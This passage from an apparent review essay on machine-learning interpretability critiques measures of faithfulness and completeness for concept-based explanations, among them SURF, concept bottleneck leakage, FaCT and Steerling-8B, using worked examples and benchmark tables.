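Deletion tests remain common. Bhusal and colleagues used one for FACE, and *FaCT* (2025) used one to compare its measure of concept importance with earlier ones. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several attempts to fix these tests. ROAR retrains the network after each deletion, which separates the effect of losing information from the effect of an unusual input, but the retrained network is no longer the one that needed explaining. ROAD fills the gaps instead of retraining, and its developers showed that the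 shape of a gap can reveal the class. For example, a network can still recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole.

Another option is to replace the removed part with realistic generated data, as *GRAIL* (2026) does for data that change over time, such as heart recordings. Across six datasets, the rank correlation between a part's importance and the model's response to its removal ranged from 0.66 to 0.92. But GRAIL uses the same kind of replacement to define the explanation and to test it, so the test could miss a fault in the generator. GRAIL also reports a completeness gap of exactly zero because it adds a residual, as MCD does.

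Even with perfect replacements, two deletion tests can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for explanations that select or weight parts of the input. One of their criteria, sufficiency, measures how much of the score remains if only the selected parts are visible. Another, comprehensiveness, measures how much the score falls without them. In an invented example, a network gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.95 for a picture with a bed, a pillow and a window:

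| Visible | Probability of "bedroom" |
|---|---|
| bed, pillow, window | 0.95 |
| bed only | 0.80 |
| pillow only | 0.10 |
| pillow, window (no bed) | 0.90 |
| bed, window (no pillow) | 0.80 |

"Bed" is the better explanation by sufficiency, because the bed alone almost preserves the probability. Removing the pillow lowers the probability by 0.15, while removing the bed lowers it by only 0.05, so "pillow" is better by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of criterion must be justified by the explanation's purpose. The same is true of concepts, and Kumar and Ahuja's purpose is to find out whether a reader could calculate the output.

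### A weighted sum and two errors

Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the input alone. For each class $i$, it predicts the logit as

$$\hat y_i = b_i + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k},$$

where $p_{i,k}$ is the value of the class's $k$-th concept, $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the importance that the method assigns to it, and $b_i$ is the network's own constant for the class. Nothing in this formula is learned during the test. Kumar and Ahuja set residuals to zero because users can't see them. In the police-van example from the previous section, where picture B had a logit of 11 and its named concepts contributed 5, SURF would record an error of 6.

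SURF has two measures of error. With $N$ pictures and $C$ classes, they are

$$\text{SURF}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat y_i|, \qquad \text{SURF}_{\text{EMD}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |p_i - \hat p_i|.$$

The first is the average error of the logits. The second compares the class probabilities $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$ computed from the logits. It is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two sets equal, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

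Kumar and Ahuja use both logit error and probability error because an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a network has 101 classes and gives one a logit of 10 and all others 0. An explanation that predicts 5 for the top class and 0 for the rest has an average logit error of only 0.05, but it lowers the top class's probability from 0.995 to 0.60, an error of 0.40. An explanation that predicts every logit 3 too high has a logit error of 3 but a probability error of 0, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

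### A check with random concepts

There is no true value of faithfulness to compare a measure with, so Kumar and Ahuja built explanations they already knew how to rank from best to worst. They used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 101 classes of Caltech-101. The first explanation, which is perfect, is the network's last layer itself. It has one concept per class, whose vector points in the same direction as the class's weight vector and whose importance is the length of that weight vector. The second explanation keeps the concept vectors but uses random importances. In the third, both the vectors and the importances are random.

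For the learned map, they trained a network with 500 hidden units in two ways. Cross-entropy loss rewards it for matching the class probabilities, and L1 loss rewards it for small absolute errors in the logits. The first number in each cell shows how often the predicted top class agreed with the network's, and the second is the probability error:

| Test | Perfect | Random importances | Random importances and vectors |
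|---|---|---|---|
| Learned map, cross-entropy | 9.02%; 0.865 | 9.02%; 0.865 | 97.6%; 0.125 |
| Learned map, L1 | 6.13%; 0.883 | 6.13%; 0.883 | 6.1%; 0.883 |
| ICE | 100%; 0 | 100%; 0 | 3.3%; 0.882 |
| SURF | 100%; 0 | 97.5%; 0.862 | 1.3%; 0.883 |

With cross-entropy, the learned map did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. The 9.02% for the perfect concepts shows that training failed to find a good map, and can't be a property of the concepts themselves. A map that recovers the right answer almost certainly exists, because each concept value in the perfect explanation is the logit, apart from a known factor and a constant. The completeness score is defined by the best possible map, so the perfect explanation would be complete. One possible reason for the failure is that Kumar and Ahuja started training at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default for the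 algorithm they used.

They also made the task harder than Yeh and colleagues did. In their formula, the map calculates each class's logit from that class's own concept values, here a single number, while Yeh and colleagues' map uses the values of all concepts.

The 97.6% is more troubling, because a learned map matched the network's top class almost every time using vectors unrelated to the network, even though its logits were off by 168 on average. This need not be an error under the definition of completeness, because even random directions carry information about the prediction, as Yeh and colleagues noted in their review. But a high score then means little unless we know what random vectors would score with the same map.

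The reversal disappears with L1 loss. Top-class agreement is then about 6% throughout, so it doesn't distinguish good concepts from random ones, though the average logit error rises from 0.54 for the perfect explanation to 1.72 for the fully random one. So the result depends heavily on how one trains the map. It doesn't show that learned maps generally favour random concepts, or that the scores Yeh and colleagues reported for animals and film reviews are wrong.

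Kumar and Ahuja correctly conclude that only SURF passes the check, but the check favors SURF. The perfect explanation is a copy of the last layer, which SURF's formula also copies, so the explanation's error is zero by construction. The other two tests don't use importances, so they could not detect the difference between the first two explanations. The most useful number in the last row may be the 97.5%, which shows that agreement on the top class is a very weak test. With random importances, the explanation still picked the network's top class almost every time, although its probabilities were nearly as wrong as those of a fully random explanation.

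### Seven methods with five concepts per class

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. For each class, they learned the concepts from the training pictures that the network assigned to that class, correctly or not, and tested them on other pictures.

| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Rank correlation of all classes | Agreement on top class |
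|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 | 90.6% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

Fully random concepts provide a baseline for these figures, with a logit error of 3.17 and a probability error of 0.883 on this network. An explanation that gave all 101 classes the same probability would probably do about as well. The last four methods in the table are no better than random concepts by logit error. ICE is clearly better than random concepts by probability error, but CRAFT is not.

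ICE agrees with the network's top class on 98.9% of pictures but misplaces 63% of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja have a good explanation for such results. ICE learns the concepts for "leopard" only from pictures of leopards, so those concepts are unreliable for estimating how strongly the network would score a picture of a chair as a leopard. Zhang and colleagues couldn't have noticed this in their own tests, because they compared logits only for the correct class and chose the top class from only five. To eliminate the remaining error, they suggested replacing the network's final layers with the explanation when it has 30 or more concepts. The explanation would then match the new classifier exactly, but accuracy would fall by 2 to 5 points.

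The sparse autoencoder's probability error of 0.195 is the lowest in the table, but it is still large. If the network gives a class a probability of 90%, an explanation with this error could give it about 70%.

Results on other networks and tasks were similar:

- For facial attributes in CelebA, MCD agreed with the network on 96.6% of them, the sparse autoencoder on 81.9% and CRAFT on 19.6%.
- When a network estimated people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanation was off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6. The network's own estimates are off by 5.14 years from people's true ages.
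- On VGG11, an older image classifier, even the sparse autoencoder had a probability error of 0.567. On Inception-V3 it had 0.226.

The sparse autoencoder had the smallest SURF errors on all three object classifiers, but it matched the classifier's top class less often than ICE did on VGG11 (62.4% versus 93.7%) and less often than MCD did on Inception-V3 (72.0% versus 89.1%). The choice between these methods therefore depends on whether one wants to explain the top class or the whole output.

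"Five concepts" also means different things for different methods. An MCD concept has dozens of dimensions, each with its own weight in the sum. Kumar and Ahuja gave the autoencoder 505 concepts shared by all classes, with five active at a time. They trained it on single positions within a picture, so the whole picture may involve many more than five if the active concepts can change from one position to the next. The two methods with the lowest errors may therefore take more effort to understand than the others.

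### More concepts don't always help

Using more than five concepts either hardly helped CDISCO, CRAFT, ICE and the method of Yeh and colleagues or made at least one of their errors worse. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off.

An explanation can get worse with more concepts because SURF's rule has to use every concept with the importance the method gives it. The best possible rule could ignore a useless concept, so adding concepts would never make it worse. Suppose a class's logit is twice the value of one concept. If a method finds that concept twice and gives both copies an importance of 2, the predicted logit is twice as high as it should be. MCD's steady improvement is consistent with this, because its concepts divide up the activations and their contributions can simply be added.

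HU-MCD had smaller errors than MCD when both used few concepts, but larger errors with longer lists, which are harder to use. Grobrügge and colleagues had reported that HU-MCD did at least as well as MCD in a deletion test, so the two kinds of test partly disagree. HU-MCD still looks like the better choice for a reader who can handle only a few concepts, since participants in its user study also recognised its concepts more often.

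Kumar and Ahuja propose to stop adding concepts where the curve levels off. Earlier teams had chosen 10 or 25 concepts without much justification. But where the curve levels off depends on the network and the method, and it may exceed the 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend as an upper limit.

### Is a weighted sum a fair test?

The formula treats each importance as the number of logit points that one unit of a concept adds, but some methods' importances measure something else. ConceptSHAP divides an accuracy score among the concepts. In the film reviews, concepts full of words like "awful" and concepts full of words like "excellent" both had positive shares, because both help to classify reviews correctly. A weighted sum with these shares would count "awful" as evidence that a review is positive. CRAFT has the same problem, because its importances measure how much the output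 varies with a concept and have no sign. This mismatch of units must explain part of these two methods' poor results.

Kumar and Ahuja's argument about the reader still applies here. If people can see the importances but can't use them to calculate the output, the explanation lacks a rule, which the method should supply. But this is a criticism of output fidelity, and the concepts themselves could still be complete. The benchmark doesn't include completeness scores for the same concepts, so we can't tell from it how far a high score falls under the simpler rule. For Yeh and colleagues' method, it also used only the five most important of 100 concepts for each class, while a completeness score applies to the full set.

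A newer measure separates the two questions. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define the completeness error as

$$\text{MCE} = \inf_{\eta}\, \text{RMSE}\big(f,\; \eta \circ C\big),$$

where $f$ is the network's output, $C$ gives the concept values, and $\eta$ is any rule at all. RMSE is the root of the average squared difference. Unlike the completeness score, this compares the explanation with the network's own outputs instead of the correct labels. It can never exceed the error of a particular rule, so the gap between the two shows how much a better rule could gain.

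Kůr and colleagues measured this gap on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts from five standard techniques, including PCA and a sparse autoencoder. The fixed rule rebuilt the activations and applied the network's last layer. They then fitted other rules to 12,500 pictures and tested them on another 12,500. The best fitted rules reduced the error by at most about 9%, and for one technique not at all. So when these explanations fail to reproduce the logits, the main reason is probably that the concepts lack the necessary information, although a larger rule with more training data might do somewhat better.

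This supports using a weighted sum at the last layer, because the fixed rule is a weighted sum for four of the five techniques. But its weights come from the network, so the finding doesn't justify SURF's use of the importances that each method supplies. It also doesn't contradict the 97.6% for random concepts, where the learned map recovered the label but missed the logits completely, because a complicated rule can apparently help a lot in recovering the label and only a little in recovering the logits.

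SURF's restriction to the final layer is harder to overcome, and Kumar and Ahuja say that extending it is important future work. At the final layer, the only remaining calculation is a weighted sum. If the network needs both a bed and a pillow to recognise a bedroom, it has combined them in an earlier layer, and an explanation of the final layer can at best show the result. Explaining earlier layers would require a rule that can express such combinations, which a weighted sum can't.

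Other audits use a fitted rule. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) perturbs an input, fits a local surrogate to how the concepts' responses change, and reports how well the surrogate predicts those changes. By Kumar and Ahuja's standards, this combines a learned surrogate with altered inputs. *ConceptSMILE* also measures whether the explanation is stable across repeated runs, which SURF doesn't.

### Fidelity without meaning

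A random vector with the right importance would get full credit under SURF if it happened to predict the logits, even if no one could interpret it. So Kumar and Ahuja want researchers to report SURF alongside a test of interpretability. This limitation matters most for sparse autoencoders, which scored best on most of the benchmark.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested the meaning of sparse autoencoder features with pairs of artificial images that differ in exactly one attribute. They matched groups of features to concepts that people had annotated. They also compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones, much as Kumar and Ahuja did. Of the measures they evaluated, only their matching procedure and their own score reliably distinguished the two.

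*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a similar problem in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. An autoencoder whose concept vectors were frozen during training explained only 43% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. Yet on a test that predicts labels from a single feature, the frozen version scored 0.67 and the fully trained one 0.72. In the image model CLIP, some trained features showed clearer concepts than random ones, but the difference wasn't always sharp.

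Accurate predictions from named concepts don't prove that the names are right either. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines concept detectors that learn from automatically generated labels. Errors in these labels don't harm the detectors as long as they aren't systematically related to the features the network has learned. But if grass causes the labelling program to apply the label "hoof", the "hoof" detector may learn to detect grass.

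*ConSim*, by Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, comes closest to testing fidelity and communication together. It gives the explanation to a simulator and measures how well the simulator predicts the model's output, so concepts that are accurate but badly communicated should score lower. The simulator is a language model, which makes the test practical to repeat for many methods. But a language model may be able to use lists of concepts that would overwhelm a person.

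## Can a network be trained so that its concepts meet all three demands?

Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark covers explanations that researchers added to networks after training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that such explanations fall short because ordinary training rewards only correct predictions. It doesn't reward a network for organising its activations into units that people recognise, or for responding sensibly when part of the input is missing. On this view, the three demands conflict because networks are explained only after they are trained, and a network that learns its concepts and its task together could avoid the conflict.

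### Predicting through labelled concepts

The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues presented in 2020. Its encoder turns the input into a value for each concept on a list, such as "has wings" or "black beak", and its head predicts the output from these values alone. The encoder learns the concepts from labels in the training data.

This makes the model complete by construction, because the input can affect the output only through the concept values. Its output fidelity is also perfect, since the head is the rule that turns the concepts into a prediction. If the head is a weighted sum, a reader can follow the arithmetic. People can also correct a wrong concept value, such as the one for "black beak", and the prediction should improve. But the design doesn't guarantee that the value called "has wings" depends only on wings.

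That depends on the training. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe several options. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{concepts}} + L_{\text{output}},$$

where the two terms measure the errors in the concept values and in the output. If λ is 0, the concept labels play no role, and the model is an ordinary network with names attached to some of its activations. In independent training, the encoder learns only from the concept labels, and the head learns from the true concept values instead of the encoder's estimates.

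### When "has wings" gives away the species

Suppose a jointly trained model has to tell crows from ravens, and "has wings" is one of its concepts. All the birds have wings, so the correct value is always 1. The encoder gives 0.91 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. After rounding, the concept is 100% accurate. But the head can calculate the log odds of "raven" as

$$1000 \times (\text{value} - 0.92),$$

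which is −10 for a crow and +10 for a raven. The model is then almost certain of its answer and always right. Its explanation is that the bird is a raven because it has wings.

The concept values here carry information that their labels do not name, which researchers call leakage. The explanation is still complete and reproduces the output, but the concept's name is misleading. If a user corrects 0.91 to the true value of 1, the log odds become +80 and the prediction changes from crow to raven. With equal numbers of both birds, correcting every value lowers the accuracy from 100% to 50%.

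*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the distinction between sufficient and minimal representations from information theory. A representation is sufficient for a variable if it keeps all the information about that variable, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Training on concept labels rewards representations that are sufficient for the concept, but does not penalise extra information that does not reduce concept accuracy.

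Leakage is especially likely if the list of concepts is too short for the task. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts don't cover. Joint training then favours an encoder that mixes clues about the spread into the value for tumour grade. If a doctor corrects the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which the value for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

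### How much information leaks

Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of bottleneck models that were about equally accurate, both on the concepts and on the output. They then replaced all the concept values with the true ones. The last column shows how far the accuracy fell below that of a head trained on true values:

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Output accuracy | Shortfall with true concept values |
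|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | raw scores, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | raw scores, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | raw scores, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

On 3dshapes, a dataset of artificial images, both models looked perfect by the usual measures, but one had a shortfall of 67 percentage points. High concept accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a concept means what its name suggests.

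A shortfall proves leakage, but its absence doesn't rule leakage out, so Parisini and colleagues also measure the extra information directly. For concept $i$, their concepts-task leakage score is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the model's value for the concept, $c_i$ the true value and $y$ the correct output. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the output, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. With equal numbers of crows and ravens, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The true value of "has wings" removes none of it and the model's value removes all of it, so the score is 1. If the model has nine other concepts that don't leak, its average score is only 0.1, so a low average can hide a concept that gives everything away.

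Across eight test settings, the correlation between the average score and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for photographs of skin lesions, one of the two real-world collections. The estimates also depend on how leakage is measured. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed another measure based on information theory and found that its stability varied with the classifier used to estimate it. Leakage scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

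A larger λ reduced leakage in the experiments by Parisini and colleagues, but never to zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, the models learned the task less well or leaked more. Independent training with yes-or-no values prevents leakage by construction. In the bird example, crows and ravens would both have a 1 for "has wings", so the model could only guess between them. Adding the concept "wedge-shaped tail", which ravens have and crows don't, would restore the accuracy without leakage. So how much accuracy is lost by rounding depends largely on whether the listed concepts are enough for the task.

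### Concept embeddings and side channels

A common way to recover accuracy is to give each concept more room. In a concept embedding model, introduced in 2022, the encoder produces two vectors for each concept: $c^+$ for its presence and $c^-$ for its absence. It also estimates the probability $p$ that the concept is present, and the head receives the mixture

$$p\,c^+ + (1-p)\,c^-.$$

Parisini and colleagues report that these models are more accurate than plain bottlenecks and often match ordinary networks.

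The two vectors depend on the input, so they can encode almost any information about it. Suppose the presence vector for "has wings" is (1, 0) for a crow and (1, 5) for a raven. If a user sets the probability to exactly 1, the head receives the whole presence vector and can still use its second entry to identify the species. The correction no longer causes a wrong answer, but only because the leaked information is still there. Parisini and colleagues therefore warn that interventions don't measure leakage in these models, and that models that leak more may even respond better to corrections. They attribute most of the gain in accuracy to the extra information about the task.

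*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* likewise suggests that concept embeddings may be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks. Consistent with this, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average concepts-task leakage of 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.052 for a plain bottleneck. These figures come from a single training run of each model, with discovered concepts, so the difference may not hold in general. Another design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Low leakage can therefore mean that a model's output does not depend on its concepts.

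Side channels let in unnamed information more openly. The head receives a separate, unlabelled description of the input alongside the concept values. For the birds, "has wings" could then stay at 1 while an extra number separates the species. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), performance can drop substantially if the head has to use the concepts alone. The paper treats the side channel itself as a route for leakage. However, readers can tell from an unnamed number that something is missing from the explanation, which they can't tell from a misleading value for "has wings".

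### FaCT and exact sums

*FaCT* gives up labels and aims for exact arithmetic. Its developers call an explanation faithful if the contributions of the concepts add up to the logit, and the contributions of the pixels add up to each concept's value. To achieve this, they use an image classifier made of B-cos units, which calculate

$$(\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(\hat w, x)|^{B-1},$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat w$ a list of weights scaled to length 1, and $B$ a fixed number. The cosine measures how well the input lines up with the weights.

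Suppose $B$ is 2 and the weights are (0.6, 0.8). The input (3, 4) points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. The input (5, 0) is equally long but has a cosine of 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. For this input, the unit gives the same output as a weighted sum with weights 0.36 and 0.48. A stack of such units also reduces to one weighted sum for any given picture, which lets researchers trace a logit back to the pixels.

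In the middle of this classifier, FaCT has a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, of which 16 to 64 can be active at each position. The remaining layers receive only the activations that the autoencoder rebuilds from these concepts, so anything it misses can't affect the output and there is no residual. Zhang and colleagues had proposed something similar for ICE, replacing a network's last layers with the explanation. FaCT's sums are exact for its own logits, but not for those of the original classifier. On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3% below that of the same classifier without the autoencoder.

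The weights change from picture to picture, so the sums for one picture don't give a rule for others. Removing a concept may also change the weights of the other concepts, in which case the logit falls by more or less than the removed concept's contribution. In the deletion test, the contributions still ranked the concepts better than older measures of importance did.

In a study of FaCT, 38 volunteers rated how meaningful they found 200 randomly chosen concepts and, for comparison, 60 of the classifier's own units, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each concept came with the ten pictures that activated it most. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the ordinary units in both early and late layers. Because the concepts were chosen at random, this result is more convincing than a few hand-picked examples.

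Highlighting the relevant pixels also seemed to help, with an average gain of about half a point in the early layer. This result is less certain, because the researchers show the comparison for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without highlights. Scores chosen for being low tend to rise when other people rate the same concepts, even if nothing else changes, and on average only about four people rated each version.

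The instructions allowed participants to give a high rating to a concept they had no word for, so the study tested whether people could recognise a pattern, but not whether they could name it or predict the output from it. A naming program produced mixed results. FaCT had misclassified a basketball picture as volleyball, and several concepts contributed to the logits for both sports. The program named two of them "balls" and "jerseys", which seems right. But for a concept that the researchers describe as limbs, the best name they could choose from its top three suggestions was "flexible".

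Some important concepts may not have a useful name. In the early layers, a small set of concepts was active in every picture, and removing them made accuracy collapse. The developers suspect these concepts represent average features that the autoencoder needs to rebuild any picture. People would struggle to learn such a concept from examples, because there are no pictures without it.

### A language model with named and unnamed concepts

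Madsen and colleagues built concepts into Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. They call an explanation faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that the explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how much the output changes when someone changes a word or a concept. *Validity* means that the model learned to handle such changes during training. Together, these conditions are stricter than output fidelity on ordinary inputs, because the explanation must also be right about altered inputs.

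Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked words, so text with missing words is a normal and valid input for it. In such a model, the masked samples used to compute interaction concepts would also be less open to the objection that the network has never encountered anything like them.

Each of Steerling's named concepts consists of a variable that the model computes with and a description for people to read. To get the descriptions, Madsen and colleagues used another language model to tag 44 million passages, then grouped about 14 million different tags into 33,732 labels. Steerling learns these along with about three times as many concepts that have no names. Before the final layer, it splits its activations $h$ into three parts:

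$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is the sum of the named concepts' vectors, each multiplied by an activation between 0 and 1. $\hat u$ is the same kind of sum for the unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The final layer is linear, so each token's logit splits into the same three parts.

If a named concept contributes 2 to a logit, setting its activation to 0 and leaving everything else alone lowers the logit by exactly 2. For this kind of change, a concept's stated contribution therefore matches its effect perfectly. But as with MCD, the residual makes the sum exact even if the concepts are useless. To keep the residual's share small, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop it during training and train the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones miss.

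To check whether this works, they measure the share of the logit that comes from concepts, adding up absolute values so that positive and negative parts don't cancel. For Steerling-8B, the share is 0.876, but this counts named and unnamed concepts together. If the named concepts contribute 6, the unnamed ones 1 and the residual 1, the share is 7/8, or 0.875, and a reader could understand most of the logit. If the named concepts contribute 1 and the unnamed ones 6, the share is still 0.875, but a reader could understand very little of the logit.

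The evidence for the names is mixed too. In one study, nine people saw lists of words typical of passages with a given label, and in 55% of responses they recognised a concept. In a second study, eight people rated how well different labels fitted such lists, without knowing where the labels came from. The automatic labels scored 3.98 out of 5 on average, and labels written by people scored 3.50. So the labels describe the word lists well, but the lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling's variables. For the variables, a language model rated each concept's description against the tokens that the concept promotes most, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

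Steerling's training also leaves some freedom in what a variable represents. Each label applies to a whole passage and is satisfied if the concept is active at any masked token in it, so a concept called "gradient clipping" could be active at an unrelated word nearby. Leakage is also possible, because the activations can take any value between 0 and 1. Madsen and colleagues reduce the incentive for it by replacing the model's named concepts with the correct ones, always at first and later half the time. But none of their four interpretability measures tests whether a concept's activation carries more information than its label.

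Changes made earlier in the network had less predictable effects. Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model after its main training by adding a concept's vector to the activations of several layers. This worked poorly for less common concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. They attribute the failures to the model never having encountered such changes, which means validity was missing. They added a steering phase to the next stage of training.

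Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models on standard benchmarks. Those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the concepts on performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without concepts, and conclude that concepts make performance worse by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. The fitted curves are hard to interpret, though, because loss fell faster with more computing power in the models with concepts. If that trend continued, they would eventually become better than ordinary models. Madsen and colleagues think the curve is too steep because the concept library holds back the smallest models. In the smallest one, the concept module accounts for about 89% of the weights.

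They also tested a version without the residual, in which the concepts account for the whole logit. It performed so much worse that they kept the residual, even though the unnamed concepts were still available to replace it.

### Where the unnamed information goes

On 3dshapes, the model with λ = 0.1 got every concept and every answer right, and its accuracy did not fall when the true concept values replaced its own. This is possible because the labelled concepts fully determine the answer. For tasks like this, training can come very close to meeting all three demands.

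Most tasks also depend on information that nobody has labelled. Designers can exclude this information and accept lower accuracy, or they can include it. If they include it through concept values or embeddings, it may end up under the wrong name. A separate channel seems better, because it makes it easier for the named concepts to match their labels and lets developers measure how much those concepts contribute. Developers would have to report that contribution separately, which Steerling's combined score doesn't do.

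FaCT shows that a network can be trained so that its explanation's sums match the model's output, with only a modest loss of accuracy. This improves on explanations that only approximate a finished network, but it doesn't make the concepts meaningful. Participants still gave some of FaCT's concepts low ratings, and its developers consider it an open question whether a model without such concepts could perform as well.

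## Is the trade-off unavoidable?

The bottleneck model for 3dshapes came so close to meeting all three demands that the trade-off cannot be a general law. The demands may still conflict for a particular network and vocabulary, and in some cases we can prove that they do. In other cases, the conflict comes from how researchers search for concepts or describe them, so a better method could remove it.

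### Same concepts, different outputs

Suppose the vocabulary for the bedroom network from the first section contains only "bed" and "pillow". A picture with a bed and a pillow scores 3 if it also has a window and 2 if it doesn't. Any rule based only on the two concepts has to give the same score in either case, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

The same test works for any fixed vocabulary. If two inputs have the same concept values but different outputs, no rule over those concepts is complete. If no such pair exists, a lookup table from concept values to outputs is exact, so a complete rule exists. Feng and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no concepts is consistent with this test, because it reaches 1 only if the network gives the same answer to all inputs with the same concept value.

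The clashes also determine how good the best rule can be. If $c(x)$ stands for the concept values of input $x$ and $y$ for the network's output, then

$$\min_g\, \mathbb{E}\big[(y - g(c(x)))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(y \mid c(x))\big].$$

The best rule $g$ predicts the average output of all inputs with the same concept values. The remaining error is the spread of outputs within each group. If half of the pictures with a bed and a pillow also have a window, the best prediction for them is 2.5, which is off by 0.5 for each picture.

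How often inputs clash depends on how finely the concepts are measured. Clashes are rare if the concept values are similarities to a vector, even a random one. Yes-or-no judgements are much coarser. Ten of them allow only 1,024 combinations, so many photographs in a collection of 10,000 must share a combination. A network rarely gives two photographs exactly the same logit, so perfect completeness for the logit is practically impossible with such concepts, but the error may be too small to matter.

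The brightness of each pixel in each colour is also a vocabulary that is complete for every image classifier. Everyone understands brightness, and the network itself can serve as the rule. But a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these concepts, and nobody could use them to predict anything. A proof that the three demands conflict therefore has to limit how long or complicated the explanation may be.

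With such a limit, we can easily prove a conflict for almost all functions. Ten yes-or-no inputs have 1,024 combinations, so there are $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, ways to assign a yes or no to each. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about $10^{295}$ texts of up to 200 characters. So fewer than one function in a trillion can have a description that short, whatever language we use. But trained networks are not random functions, and they may well be among the exceptions. In the measurements of interaction concepts, 100 effects were enough to reproduce 1,024 outputs closely.

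### Three in a row

Interaction concepts could meet all three demands in tic-tac-toe. A player wins by being the first to fill a row, column or diagonal of the three-by-three board with their own mark. Each of these eight lines is a combination of three input variables that people can name, such as "the middle row".

An ideal tic-tac-toe network would output 1 if X has a complete line and 0 otherwise. In this example, masking a square makes it blank. If X has filled only the middle row, that row is the only interaction with an effect, and its effect is 1. If X has filled both the middle row and the middle column, each has an effect of 1 and the interaction among all five squares has an effect of −1, so the sum is still 1. The explanation matches the output on every masked board, and anyone who knows the game can understand it.

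Li and Zhang trained two networks to classify whether X had won from final tic-tac-toe positions, with each square coded as 1 for X, −1 for O and 0 for blank. Both networks were right 100% of the time. For one of them, Li and Zhang illustrate interactions on boards where X had filled the middle row or the right-hand column, but they don't state in the text how often the strongest interactions match the eight winning lines. Checking this would take little computation, because a nine-square board has only 512 masked versions.

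There are two reasons to expect an imperfect match. Across all their datasets, Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. If this range also applies to tic-tac-toe, the lists are much longer than the ideal network's one or three interactions. They also masked a square by replacing its value with that square's average over all boards, usually a fraction that no real board contains.

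Perfect accuracy also doesn't show that the networks look for lines. If X moves first, X has one more mark than O when X wins, and the two have equally many when O wins. Counting the marks is therefore enough to tell who won on any final board with an empty square. On full boards, X always has five marks and O four, so a network must look for lines to distinguish a win from a draw. If a network relied partly on counting, single squares would have effects that don't correspond to winning lines.

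### Odd or even

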